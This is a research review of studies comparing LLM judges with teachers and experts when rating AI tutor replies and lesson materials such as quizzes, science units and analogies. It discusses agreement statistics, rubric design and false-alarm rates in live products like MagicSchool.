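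The judge matched the tutors much less well on usefulness than on caring, although the tutors' ratings of the two were equally reliable. The researchers defined a useful reply as one that helps the pupil recognise and correct the mistake, rather than supplying the answer. A judge therefore has to predict what the pupil will do with the reply to rate its usefulness, while caring is largely visible in the wording.

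The sample is small, however. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.26 to 0.74 for usefulness and from 0.62 to 0.89 for caring. The intervals overlap, so the true difference may be smaller than the one in the table.

Cho and colleagues then had GPT-4o extract advice from conversations with expert tutors and use it to write new replies. GPT-4o scored these replies 0.675 points higher than the experts' own. A rank correlation of 0.71 gives only limited support for that comparison, because GPT-4o could rank replies roughly as tutors do and still score model-written ones too high. Grok 4 Fast, a model from another company, gave broadly similar results when it scored the same replies. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o was favoring its own writing, but both judges may score model-written text too high.

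### The Socratic-dialogue pilot

In *Automating Pedagogical Evaluation of LLM-based Conversational Agents*, Pauzi, Dodman and Mavrikis (2025) found a wider spread between qualities. GPT-4o wrote 90 turns of dialogue between a student and a tutor, who either led the student by questions (the Socratic method) or did not. Twelve people and an LLM judge, Google's LearnLM 2.0 Flash Experimental, answered the same yes-or-no questions about each dialogue. On the questions about mistakes, they could also answer "not applicable".

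| Question about the tutor | Kappa between judge and human raters |
|---|---|
| Is the tone encouraging? | 0.97 (mean) |
| Is it clear what the student should do next? | 0.83 (mean) |
| Does the tutor help without giving the answer? | 0.62 (median) |
| Is the dialogue natural? | 0.39 (mean) |
| Does the tutor show that they noticed the mistake? | 0.28 (median) |
| Does the tutor recognise that the student made a mistake? | 0.20 (median) |

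Pauzi and colleagues conclude that the judge handles clear, surface-level qualities well but struggles with subtle ones such as recognising errors. They may be right, but the pilot can't establish this. It doesn't report how closely the human raters agreed with each other, so we can't tell whether mistakes were harder for the judge to assess than for people. Also, only two of the twelve raters worked in education, and five were unfamiliar with the Socratic method.

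The kappas also seem to come from just six dialogues, covering three stages of an exercise in two tutoring styles, so a single verdict has a large effect. If a judge and a rater both label the same three dialogues "yes", their kappa is 1.00. If the rater labels one more "yes", kappa falls to 0.67.

The exercise may have lowered agreement about mistakes. The students were drawing a concept map of how their school could replace its paper registers with an IT system. It is much less obvious what counts as a mistake in such a plan than in algebra, where 2(x + 3) = 2x + 3 is wrong. If the judge counts an incomplete suggestion as a mistake and the rater doesn't, they will give different answers even if they agree about everything the tutor did.

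### Panorama's school assistant

In *Assessing the Quality of an AI Teacher and School Staff Assistant* (Cattell, 2025), the American company Panorama Education studied its own assistant, Solara, which helps teachers and school staff with tasks such as lesson and attendance plans. Although Solara is not a tutor, the study is useful because it reports how well people agreed with each other as well as with the judges. Three people rated 20 chats from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. Three LLM judges (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Amazon's Nova Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) rated those chats and 100 others.

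Agreement on the five-point scale was low, so Cattell merged the ratings into negative, neutral and positive, and counted "not applicable" as neutral. The table gives the percentage of matching ratings after that change.

| Quality | Two people | A person and a judge | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 78% | 84% | 87% |
| Coherence and clarity | 70% | 83% | 97% |
| Helpfulness | 65% | 77% | 87% |
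| Factual accuracy | 42% | 57% | 93% |
| Conciseness | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| Pedagogical value | 55% | 54% | 97% |
| Fairness | 70% | 39% | 57% |

On pedagogical value, the judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. Agreement was low in both cases, which is a problem with the question as much as with the judges. Solara's users sometimes ask for things like an email to a parent, and the human raters disagreed about whether pedagogical value applied to such requests. The judges almost always gave a rating, and they agreed with one another 97% of the time, so a developer who looked only at agreement between judges would have thought this one of the most reliable ratings in the study.

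The judges did far worse than the people only on fairness, but this result is also hard to interpret. One rater marked fairness "not applicable" in 18 of the 20 chats and another did so in 15. Merging these with neutral ratings made the two raters appear to agree. The judges never used the "not applicable" option, so a judge that found a chat fair and gave it a 4 counted as disagreeing with a person who thought there was nothing to rate. The 39% is therefore weak evidence about whether the judges can detect bias.

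Cattell did not trust the ratings for either quality. For fairness, instead of using ratings, she asked three models for the same attendance plan, changed only the student's name, and measured how much the answers differed. This method can't show whether a plan is fair, but it doesn't require raters to agree.

The agreement percentages don't correct for chance, and on several qualities most ratings were positive, so some agreement was inevitable. Neither the human raters nor the LLM judges saw the student data and documents that users had attached to their chats, which made factual accuracy especially hard to rate. With only 20 chats, one changed rating moves the agreement between two raters by five percentage points.

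### An expert's answer as a reference

A developer can make a judge's task easier by giving it an expert's answer. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* uses a judge that scores replies from 0 to 5 against such an answer and also marks down needless additions. In one example, a student had converted angles to radians without saving the results. The AI reply explained this correctly but added a tip about rounding the final distance, so both the judge and the expert gave it a 4.

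On the 100 calibration replies, the judge came within one point of the expert's score 92% of the time. That figure can include disagreements about whether a reply is acceptable to show a student. The rubric sets the minimum acceptable score at 3, so if the judge gives a reply 3 and the expert gives it 2, their scores are within one point but the judge approves a reply that the expert would reject.

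Only one expert scored the replies, so the study has no measure of how closely two experts would agree. The weighted kappa of 0.655 could be near the highest agreement achievable, or well below what a second expert would reach. The researchers also report no test of the judge without the reference answer, so it isn't clear how much the reference helped. The 2023 maths test, in which GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had a reference, suggests the benefit can be large.

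All 100 calibration replies came from language models, but the researchers then used the judge to compare models with the course's own teaching staff. The staff's answers averaged 2.93 and Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 3.34. The researchers conclude from this that models can surpass typical educators, but the calibration didn't test whether the judge scores human answers accurately. The averages also cover different sets of questions, since the staff had answered only 134 of the 170. Having an expert score a few dozen of the staff's answers would test the conclusion much more directly.

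### MRBench and the BEA 2025 competition

Many studies of AI tutors use their own definitions of a good reply, which makes their results difficult to compare. Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, proposed a common set of eight dimensions for replies to a student who has made a mistake or is confused:

| Dimension | What the rater decides | Desired answer |
|---|---|---|
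| Mistake identification | Does the reply recognise the mistake? | Yes |
| Mistake location | Does it point to a genuine mistake and where it is? | Yes |
| Revealing the answer | Does it give the final answer? | No |
| Providing guidance | Is there a correct and relevant hint, explanation or example? | Yes |
| Actionability | Is it clear what the student should do next? | Yes |
| Coherence | Does it fit what the student said before? | Yes |
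| Tutor tone | Is it encouraging, neutral or offensive? | Encouraging |
| Human-likeness | Does it sound natural? | Yes |

On most dimensions, raters can also answer "to some extent". They rate each dimension separately because a reply can succeed on one and fail on another. For example, "24 × 10 = ?" tells the student what to do next but offers no guidance. Separate ratings also show how tutors differ, including weaknesses that a single overall score could hide. GPT-4 recognised the student's mistake in 94% of its replies but gave away the answer in about 47%.

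The accompanying dataset, MRBench, contains 192 maths conversations and 1,596 replies from seven language models and from human tutors. Four trained raters with postgraduate degrees in computer science labelled the replies. Two raters independently labelled 40 conversations, with an average kappa of 0.71. Maurya and colleagues did not require teaching experience because they wanted raters to take the viewpoint of a potential user or student. A judge that matched these labels perfectly would still need testing against teachers, who might have a different idea of useful guidance.

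The researchers tested two judges on MRBench, Prometheus 2, an open model trained to evaluate other models' text, and the small Llama 3.1 8B. Most of their correlations with the human labels were negative, so they tended to give higher ratings to replies that people rated lower. Human-likeness was the exception, with a low positive correlation.

Maurya and colleagues suggest that the models had too little training in teaching concepts. A preference for complete answers could also have contributed, since MRBench treats giving away the answer as a fault. The researchers used only one prompt and called the experiments preliminary. These results are a poor guide to current judges, but they show that training a model to evaluate general text doesn't make it a good judge of tutoring.

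In the BEA 2025 shared task, a research competition, teams built systems to label tutors' replies automatically. In *LexiLogic at BEA 2025 Shared Task*, Bhattacharyya, Roy and colleagues (2025) describe an entry that covered five dimensions, including the identification and location of mistakes. They fine-tuned language models for the task, training them further on labelled examples, whereas an LLM judge works from a prompt. Fine-tuning can teach a model how a particular group applies a rubric, but it needs many human labels, and the model may also learn that group's errors.

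AITutor-EvalKit packages this kind of automatic evaluation as software that lets educators and researchers inspect ratings of AI tutors. The accuracy of those ratings still depends on the underlying models and labels.

### TutorMoments

MRBench always counts revealing the answer as a fault, and many rubrics always count a hint as a strength. But a pupil who already understands may learn more from a harder question than from another hint. Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026), from a non-profit research institute, tests whether an AI tutor gives the kind of help that suits the situation. Zhang, Ross and colleagues, in *When Help is Unhelpful*, describe the method:

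1. A maths teacher reads a transcript of real one-to-one tutoring and marks a moment when the tutor had to choose between two actions. One is scaffolding, which makes the task more accessible, and the other is a push for rigour, which asks the pupil to do harder thinking.
2. Several teachers independently describe the situation, what the tutor did and how well it worked, in their own words.
3. A language model sorts these descriptions by whether the moment called for scaffolding or rigour. If the teachers disagree, the majority decides.
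4. The AI tutor receives the transcript up to the marked moment and takes over. It writes three messages, and a simulated pupil played by Claude Opus 4.6 writes two.
5. A language model describes what the AI tutor did, and a classifier decides whether it scaffolded, pushed for rigour or helped too much. The tutor scores a point if its action fits the moment.

All 27 teachers had taught maths for more than three years. They marked 1,536 moments in 122 transcripts, averaging 3.5 annotations per moment. Because their labels exist before any AI tutor takes over, the classifier only has to recognise what the tutor did, not work out what the pupil needed. But a language model converts the teachers' descriptions into labels, so its errors could affect the standard those labels set.

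Ai2 validated the classifier against the teachers' annotations and found that it detected pushes for rigour less reliably than scaffolding. Missed pushes can lower tutors' scores and narrow the gaps between them. For example, if the classifier detected 70% of real pushes and never reported a false one, a tutor that pushed in 60% of the moments that call for it would score 42%, and one that pushed in 40% would score 28%. The tutors would still be ranked correctly, but the gap between them would shrink from 20 points to 14.

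The human tutors in the transcripts scored 0.458 for appropriate scaffolding and only 0.182 for appropriate rigour. Missed detections could account for part of the low rigour score. The choice of moments could also have lowered it, because the teachers looked for places where the tutoring could have gone better. Ai2 therefore warns against reading the results as proof that AI tutors outperform human ones.

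A tutor's score also depends on the mix of moments. The teachers' annotations produced 738 scaffolding moments and 260 rigour moments, so a tutor that always offered scaffolding would choose the right kind of action 74% of the time without adapting to the pupil. The later leaderboard, Ai2's *TutorMoments-Preview*, uses 520 moments split evenly between the two kinds, which cuts that figure to 50%.

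### Does agreement fall when raters must infer more?

A judge can rate tone almost entirely from the tutor's words, but to rate usefulness it has to infer what the student misunderstands and how she will respond. If judges find such inferences difficult, their agreement with teachers should be high on qualities like tone and low on qualities like usefulness. The studies by Cho, Pauzi and Cattell allow a rough test of this. The middle columns of this table show qualities that require little inference about the student, and the last column shows one that requires more.

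| Study and measure | Little inference, high agreement | Little inference, low agreement | More inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, rank correlation | Caring, 0.79 | Sounding human, 0.53 | Usefulness, 0.54 |
| Pauzi and colleagues, kappa | Encouraging tone, 0.97 | Natural dialogue, 0.39 | Recognising a mistake, 0.20 |
| Cattell, matching ratings | Coherence, 83% | Conciseness, 56% | Pedagogical value, 54% |

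Comparing the second column with the last shows the expected pattern. But in each study, agreement was also low on a quality that requires little inference about the student. People have no shared standard for how natural a dialogue should sound or how short an answer should be. In the two studies that measured agreement between people, it was lower for sounding human and conciseness than for caring and coherence. Low agreement can therefore result from a vague standard as well as from a difficult inference.

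Cho's result for usefulness is the best evidence that inference itself affects agreement, because the judge matched the human ratings poorly even though those ratings were reliable. But the result comes from 40 replies and an old judge model. The other studies can't separate the effect of inference from that of unreliable human ratings, since Pauzi and colleagues report no human baseline and Cattell's raters disagreed about what pedagogical value meant.

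Studies may define the same label differently. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), a blind comparison of human and AI tutors, told raters that a conversation has better scaffolding if the student does most of the work with only gentle nudges. TutorMoments defines scaffolding as making a task more accessible, and treats too much of it as a separate fault. A tutor who says almost nothing while a capable pupil works would do well on scaffolding in the blind comparison, but would not be scaffolding at all in TutorMoments. A judge's agreement with people on scaffolding in one study therefore can't predict its agreement in the other.

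The two causes of low agreement need different fixes. If people disagree about the standard, the developer needs a clearer rubric and better training for the raters, and changing the judge won't help. If people agree with each other but not with the judge, an expert can make the inference in advance and write it into the criteria, as in TutorBench. For the algebra reply, the criterion "Does the tutor identify the misconception?" would become "Does the tutor draw attention to the fact that the 2 must also multiply the 3?"

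A developer can write such criteria for a fixed set of test questions and reuse them for every new version of the tutor. It isn't practical to have experts write them for every live conversation, where pupils make mistakes that nobody has diagnosed yet. A judge that does well on the fixed set may do worse on live conversations, so the developer should also have teachers rate a sample of the tutor's live replies.

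## What have comparisons with teachers shown about judges of lesson materials?

A quiz question or lesson plan is easier to rate than a tutor's reply in one respect, because the rater doesn't have to reconstruct a conversation. But the rater still has to predict what pupils of a certain age will find hard. The main comparisons of LLM judges with teachers and subject experts cover quiz questions, science units and teaching analogies. They all used judge models older than the strongest ones available in December 2026.

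### Oak National Academy's quiz questions

Oak National Academy is a publicly funded body in England that makes free teaching resources. Teachers use its AI tool, Aila, to build a lesson step by step, with a quiz at the start and end. In *Auto-Evaluation*, Clark, Dowland and colleagues (2024) had the August 2024 version of GPT-4o judge 4,985 Aila lessons in five subjects for pupils aged 5 to 16. Users created 2,249 of these lessons, and Aila produced the rest without user input. The judge applied 24 criteria and gave a reason for each verdict. It gave scores from 1 to 5 on 19 criteria, such as whether explanations address misconceptions, and true-or-false answers on the other five, such as whether a quiz repeats a question.

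Scores were consistently low on one criterion, which asked whether the options in a multiple-choice question were "minimally different", so that the wrong options, known as distractors, would be tempting. Oak recruited 20 of its own qualified teachers, with an average of 14 years' experience, to rate questions on the same criterion and explain their scores. Oak had assigned questions without separating primary from secondary expertise, and it excluded one teacher's ratings for that reason. The other 19 rated 311 questions, with one teacher per question. The judge's score for each question was the average of ten attempts.

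The judge scored 232 of the 311 questions lower than the teacher did and 19 higher. Both the judge and Aila ran on GPT-4o, so a judge can be too harsh even on text from its own model.

The written reasons help explain the gap. One question asked what type of government France had immediately after the Revolution. The correct answer was a constitutional monarchy, and the distractors were a democratic republic, an absolute monarchy and a socialist state. The teacher gave this a 4. The judge's average score was 1.5, with the explanation that each option was a fundamentally different political structure. The judge applied the rubric's phrase "minimally different" literally, while the teacher, given the same wording, rated whether a pupil might believe the wrong options. The rubric was at least as much at fault as the model.

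### How the teachers' reasons changed the prompt

Clark and colleagues used the teachers' explanations to revise the judge's prompt:

1. They grouped the reasons for scores of 1, 3 and 5 into themes.
2. They examined questions that the judge had scored 1 or 2 and the teacher 4 or 5.
3. They told the judge to consider whether the distractors were plausible, belonged with the correct answer and had a similar structure. They added that failing on one of these points need not mean a low score.
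4. They added 11 example questions, each with a score and a reason.
5. They had the judge score the 311 questions again.

These are some of the themes:

| Teachers' reason | Times given | Average score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distractors have the opposite sentiment to the answer | 27 | 1.5 | A question asks for a positive effect, and only one option is positive |
| The correct answer has a different structure | 21 | 1.9 | "Being one of the driest places on Earth" appears beside "Its snowy mountains" |
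| The correct answer repeats words from the question | 11 | 1.7 | A question about factorising has one option that mentions factorising |
| The distractors don't address typical misconceptions | 10 | 2.6 | An event has a probability of 0.5, and the wrong options for its opposite include 0 and 1 |
| The distractors include common misconceptions | 8 | 5.0 | Cotton, sugar and rice appear as alternatives to tobacco, early Virginia's main crop |

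The first three faults let a pupil find the right answer without knowing the subject. The original prompt mentioned none of them.

Agreement rose after the revision but remained low:

| Measure | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 3.83 | 2.95 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Same score as the teacher | 19% | 27% |
| Two or more points apart | 50% | 39% |
| Judge lower than the teacher | 75% | 62% |
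| Judge higher than the teacher | 6% | 11% |

Mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between the judge's scores and the teachers'. Its square root gives a typical gap, which fell from about 2.0 points to 1.7 on a 1-to-5 scale, where the largest possible gap is 4. A judge that gave every question a 3 would have had a lower mean squared error than the revised judge, unless teachers had rated about two-thirds of the questions 1 or 5. But always giving a 3 would produce a weighted kappa of 0, so the revised judge's 0.32 shows that its scores contain some information about quality.

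Part of the improvement came from the judge becoming less strict. Based on the published counts, its average score was 1.1 to 1.5 points below the teachers' with the original prompt and 0.6 to 1.1 points below with the revised one. Moving the average closer to the teachers' in this way reduces squared error even if the judge gets no better at telling good questions from bad ones.

Oak also did not measure the improvement on held-out questions. Both columns of results cover the same 311 questions, and the themes and apparently the 11 examples in the new prompt came from those questions too. The examples could account for at most 11 of the 25 extra exact matches. But the researchers also wrote the new guidance after studying where the judge and the teachers disagreed on these questions, so the gain on new questions is probably smaller. Having teachers rate another hundred or so questions would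 show how much of the gain remains.

### What Oak can do with this judge

The revised judge gave a 1 to 78% of the questions that teachers had rated 1, the same share as before. But teachers had given a 1 to only 22% of the questions that the judge rated 1, so the judge gave that score about 3.5 times as often as teachers did. Most of the gain was at the top of the scale, where the share of teachers' 5s that the judge also gave a 5 rose from 4% to 18%.

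Clark and colleagues prefer a judge that is too strict to one that is too lenient, because a strict judge is more likely to flag potential problems. That is reasonable if a person reviews the flagged questions and has time to. The scores are too inaccurate to use for deleting questions automatically. A score of 5 isn't enough to certify a question as good either, because teachers agreed with only half of the judge's 5s.

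According to Oak National Academy's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, a public record from December 2024, Oak also uses its judges to check that a change to Aila has worked without making something else worse. A strict judge can still do this if it is equally strict with the old and new versions. The 311 ratings don't test whether it is, because they don't compare versions.

Oak has since put the teachers' findings into Aila's own prompt. Clark, Dowland and colleagues write in *How can we drive up quality standards in AI-generated teaching resources?* that this improved the quiz questions, but they give no measurement. The judge's scores would be circular evidence of that improvement, because Aila and its judge now work from the same findings.

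A randomised trial provides some independent evidence about Aila, but not about its judge. In the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend planning lessons?*, resources from teachers allocated to Aila were no worse than those from the comparison group in independent teacher assessments. But teachers used Aila for only about 7% of lessons in an average week, and many adapted its output before using it.

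No two teachers rated the same question, so it isn't clear how much higher Oak's kappa could have gone. Raters can agree closely about distractors after training. In *Cognitively Diverse Multiple-Choice Question Generation* (2026), two experts practised on 100 questions and refined their rubric over three rounds. They then rated 200 AI-written questions and reached a weighted kappa of 0.80 on whether the distractors were plausible and 0.85 on the distractors' linguistic features. Oak's teachers had one broad criterion covering both qualities, so some of their disagreement with the judge may reflect differences between teachers.

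The timing of a check can also affect a comparison. Oak's separate safety judge checks each section of a lesson as Aila writes it, according to *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (Clark, Benton and colleagues, 2025). The judge may block a lesson called "weapons of mass destruction" on the title alone, although the finished lesson might be a suitable discussion of ethics for 15- and 16-year-olds. When the researchers ran the judge on finished lessons, its labels often differed from those in live use. They then repeated the test section by section. Ratings of finished lessons would not have shown how the judge performs in the product.

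### Experts' verdicts on three science judges

In 2026, Peng He, Zhaohui Li and colleagues published a study of science materials that shares its short title, *Judging the Judges*, with the study of length preferences described earlier. They selected 12 high-quality units from American school programmes such as OpenSciEd and used the EQuIP rubric, whose nine criteria cover how a lesson combines scientific ideas with practical work, supports pupils and monitors their progress. The units were established curriculum materials rather than AI output, but a developer could apply the same rubric to AI-written lessons.

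GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each criterion from 0 to 3 and gave a reason and a suggestion for improvement. Two science education experts then marked whether they agreed with each score, reason and suggestion.

| Judge | Average score | Experts accept the score | Experts accept the reason | Experts accept the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 84% | 85% | 77% |
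| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.18 | 37% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.96 | 87% | 92% | 89% |

The study reports agreement by model and subject but not by each of the nine criteria, so it can't show which criteria are suitable for an LLM judge to score. Experts accepted about 65% of scores in Earth science, 71% in life science and 72% in physical science.

A program that always answered 3 would have roughly matched Gemini's 87%, because Gemini's average of 2.96 out of 3 means it gave the top score at least 95% of the time. Every unit came from a validated programme, so the study can't show whether Gemini would give a poor unit a low score. The experts also saw each judge's score and reasoning before responding, so their verdicts were not blind.

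The researchers argue that disagreement reflects different ideas of good teaching, not just model error. Their best evidence comes from the human experts. In one lesson, eight-year-olds build sculptures that balance on a point. One expert gave the lesson a 3 because the pupils predict, test and revise. The other gave it a 1 because nothing prompts them to use ideas such as force, so the lesson could become arts and crafts. Both experts understood the lesson but disagreed about whether a science lesson must make its scientific ideas explicit.

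The evidence about the models is weaker. Experts accepted 82% of Claude's reasons but only 37% of its scores, so it often identified points they considered valid but scored the lesson lower than they would have. This could mean that Claude applied different criteria for good teaching, or that it applied the same criteria but used the scale more harshly. The researchers' description of Claude as rule-based and Gemini as holistic rests largely on one lesson about insulating a cup, which Claude scored 1, GPT-4o scored 2 and Gemini scored 3.

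Mistakes in the prompt could also explain some of the disagreement. The published prompt refers to a physical science lesson, although two-thirds of the subjects were different, and lists only eight of the nine criteria. The researchers also don't report repeated scores for the same lesson, so random variation could explain some differences.

A follow-up could separate these explanations. The experts would first rate the lessons without seeing the judges' output. If Claude ranked the lessons in the same order as the experts but scored them lower, the difference would mainly be in strictness. The researchers could then specify in the rubric whether lessons must name their scientific ideas, and have the experts and judges score the lessons again. If the gap closed, that would suggest they had read the rubric differently, but a remaining gap could come from error or a deeper difference in standards.

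### Tests with deliberately bad examples

A judge needs to be tested on both good and poor materials, but in many studies people review only some of the materials it evaluated. In *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026), a panel of judges rejected about 36% of AI-written exercises for Advanced Placement courses, which are college-level courses taught in American high schools. Eight teachers reviewed 446 exercises that had passed and rated 86.5% of them good. Their ratings show how many poor exercises the panel accepted, but not how many good ones it rejected.

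Checking only disputed items can miss mistakes that all the judges share. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* reports a human review of 1,616 AI-written maths problems on which GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had not all agreed. The human verdict matched the majority in 73.8% of cases, but the review excluded problems on which all three models made the same mistake.

Noviello, Birillo and Migut (2026), in *ANVIL*, created poor examples because there were too few. Their system writes analogies for computer science topics and turns them into animations. Eleven university educators rated its output on nine topics. The educators gave the analogies separate scores from 1 to 4 for how fully they covered the concept and how well their parts corresponded to those of the concept.

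The educators' alpha was at most 0.15, mainly because they split between 3 and 4. Grouping the scores into low (1–2) and high (3–4) raised the share of exact matches, but alpha stayed at or below 0.18 because nearly all the ratings were high. The researchers therefore added three plausible but incorrect analogies and compared GPT-5.2's scores with the human standard:

| Quality | Alpha on four levels | Alpha on two levels |
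|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the concept | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Strength of the correspondence | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The two-level results show that GPT-5.2 could tell these three bad analogies from the good ones almost perfectly. With only 12 analogies, a single disagreement lowers alpha to 0.81. The paper also doesn't describe educators rating the three bad analogies, so the human standard for those may just be that the researchers meant them to be bad.

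It is easier to tell good material from plainly bad material than to grade the middle of a scale, because small scoring errors rarely turn a bad rating into a good one or the reverse. Suppose a judge's scores vary randomly around the right value with a standard deviation of 0.6. An analogy that deserves 1.2 will score above 2.5, the boundary between low and high, only about 1.5% of the time. One that deserves 3.4 will score above 3.5, and so round to 4 instead of 3, about 43% of the time. A bad analogy also tends to contain a fault that a rater can point to, such as a false correspondence, whereas the difference between a "consistent" correspondence and a "robust" one is much less definite.

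For the same reason, adding bad examples raises agreement figures without making the judge any better at telling apart analogies in the middle of the scale. Suppose a judge and an expert each give nine analogies either 3 or 4 and match on five, with four 4s each. Their weighted kappa is 0.10. If three bad analogies are added and both give them 1, kappa rises to 0.87. GPT-5.2's alpha of 0.66 therefore doesn't mean it was more reliable than the educators, whose 0.15 came from a set without the bad examples. The researchers also compared the judge with the educators' median score, which is steadier than any one person's.

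Deliberate faults are most informative when the developer also makes harmless changes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) presents tests that alter a response so its rating should change, or paraphrase it so the rating should stay the same. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, apply the same principle to the judge's prompt and rubric as well. For Oak's question about Virginia, a developer could replace "rice" with "bicycles", which should lower the score, and then reorder the original options, which shouldn't affect it.

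These tests can reveal faults that ordinary agreement figures don't show. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that models reading only the surface form of answers could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a general chat benchmark. But artificial faults may be more obvious than real ones, so passing such a test is only a minimum requirement.

### What teachers' reasons add to their scores

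Teachers gave an average score of 3 to Oak's quiz questions with each of four faults: one distractor that stood out, two that stood out, a lack of challenge, and options from different categories. A developer who saw only the score would not know whether to replace one option, replace two or make the whole question harder.

Comparing explanations can also show that a judge and a teacher gave the same score for different reasons. With the revised prompt, the judge gave the French Revolution question a 4, matching the teacher, so a numerical comparison would count the question as a complete success. But the teacher had taken off a point because pupils studying the Revolution might not know what socialism was, while the judge objected that socialism was not a prominent ideology at the time. If a class had already studied socialism, only the judge's objection would still apply.

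Educators who discussed ANVIL's animations gave similarly specific criticism. One animation showed a stack, a data structure in which a program can reach only the most recently added item, as a pile of pancakes. The educators objected that showing the whole pile made this restriction less obvious. A developer can learn from this objection which part of the concept the picture obscures, whereas a low clarity rating could have been about the layout or the text.

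A teacher's reason is still only one person's view. Oak's revised prompt includes an example that recommends 0.2 or −0.5 as wrong answers for a question about a probability of 0.5. With one teacher per question, Oak had no second opinion on whether pupils make those mistakes. Another teacher of the subject should check each reason before it becomes an instruction to the judge.

The judge's reasons also need checking. Clark and colleagues report that these reasons now match the teachers' themes, but the revised prompt lists those themes as headings, so the judge could repeat the terms without applying them well. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that further analysis is necessary. A direct test would be to show teachers the judge's reasons for new questions, without the scores, and ask whether each fault the judge names is present.

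## Why do judges flag so many acceptable responses in live products?

Researchers often test a judge on a sample with plenty of bad items. In a live product, nearly every reply is acceptable, and this alone can make most of the judge's flags wrong. Suppose 10 of an AI tutor's 10,000 replies are bad, and the judge flags 9 of them along with 1% of the 9,990 acceptable replies. That makes about 100 wrong flags, so only 9 of about 109 flags, or 8%, are right.

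The share of flags that are right is the judge's precision:

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of replies that are bad, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The table changes one of these at a time:

| | Bad replies flagged | Acceptable replies flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Judge catches all 10 bad replies | 10 | 100 | 9% |
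| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 100 replies are bad instead of 10 | 90 | 99 | 48% |

When failures are rare, reducing false alarms greatly increases the share of flags that are correct, while improving detection barely changes it. The last row also shows that if a developer improves a product by cutting the number of bad replies from 100 to 10, that share falls from 48% to 8%, although the judge hasn't changed.

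*HALLMARK* (2026) measured this effect in tools that check research papers for invented references. When about 2% of references are invented, only one in every 6 to 10 flags from the best tools is correct. The most aggressive tools detect at least 87% of the invented references, but fewer than one in 35 of their flags is correct.

*SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge to check whether a maths tutor followed rules such as "do not solve for the student". The judge was right in 84.4% of 3,145 checks, and it wrongly reported a violation 2.36 times as often as it missed one. The researchers had made half of the tutor's responses break a rule. Assuming that half of the checks were also real violations, the judge caught about 91% of them and wrongly flagged about 22% of the other checks, so 81% of its flags were right. If only 5% of checks were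 real violations and the error rates stayed the same, 18% of its flags would be right.

Running several judges increases false alarms. If 21 judges each independently and wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable replies, 19% of those replies would get at least one flag.

### Where MagicSchool's false alarms came from

MagicSchool runs 21 judges that check for failures such as excessive praise, answers given away or text that breaks off. Analysts review their flags and decide whether the product needs changing. In September 2026, Rohlfs and colleagues reported that false alarms had come to dominate the analysts' queue. Over six months, the judges ran 2.5 million evaluations and recorded 140,000 failures, 94% of which a second model did not confirm. Some of the unconfirmed flags may still have been correct, since the second model could have been too lenient.

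For a closer check, the team used a benchmark of 2,482 cases, each pairing an invented request from a teacher or student with Claude Sonnet 4.5's reply. The original judges, each a single run of Sonnet 4.5, raised 4,002 flags, with at least one on 84% of the cases. Reviewers upheld 24 of the flags, or 0.6%.

Judges flagged many acceptable responses mainly because a few criteria were vague. According to the published rates, the judge for shallow reasoning flagged 55% of the benchmark and the judge for AI-style writing flagged 44%, which together made up 61% of the 4,002 flags. A judge can find some lack of depth in almost any short reply. Long checklists made this worse because each item gave the judge another reason to fail a reply.

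Missing context can also cause false alarms. Many of MagicSchool's judges receive only a single reply, so they can wrongly fail one that follows an unusual request exactly.

The judge model can also change. In one incident, a vendor's upgrade to the model behind the factual-accuracy judge cut the pass rate from 97% to 11% in a single day, and the team had to spend time confirming that the product hadn't deteriorated. But Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that Qwen 3.6 scored research proposals more leniently than Qwen 3.5. The direction of a shift is therefore hard to predict, and developers have to recheck the judge after each change.

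False alarms do more harm when they reach teachers. MagicSchool uses a separate judge, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, to screen student messages for signs of self-harm or distress and alert the teacher immediately. In Anthropic's customer interview *MagicSchool on building a safety layer for millions of student conversations*, Rohlfs says that educators stop taking alerts seriously if too many concern normal messages. MagicSchool reports a threefold reduction in false alarms but doesn't say how many real cases the new system misses.

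### Three changes

To shorten the analysts' queue, Rohlfs and colleagues now have most of the judges run the same model with the same rubric three to five times, stopping at the first pass. A reply goes into the main queue only if every run fails it, and an acceptable reply usually needs few extra calls. The system records split verdicts separately at a lower priority.

The team also chose a model for each criterion. Sonnet 4.5 handles 12 of the 21, mostly those about tone, writing and teaching. GPT-5.4 handles eight, including mathematical errors and truncated text, and Haiku 4.5 handles one.

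Third, the team softened the rubrics in up to three ways. Under some, the judge now passes a reply if the violation is debatable. Others require the fault to dominate the reply, so one lapse isn't enough. For 11 judges, the team simplified the checklist and asked whether the reply as a whole showed the failure.

The rubric for sycophancy, meaning excessive or unearned praise, combines all three. One part of the old version failed any reply with three or more praise phrases close together. This caught warm but useful feedback, such as a reply that told a student her paragraph identified both causes correctly and then helped her sharpen the second. Under the new version, a reply fails only if all four of these conditions hold:

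1. The judge can quote the offending text.
2. The fault is unambiguous on a careful first reading.
3. Sycophancy is the main substance of the reply, rather than something surrounded by teaching.
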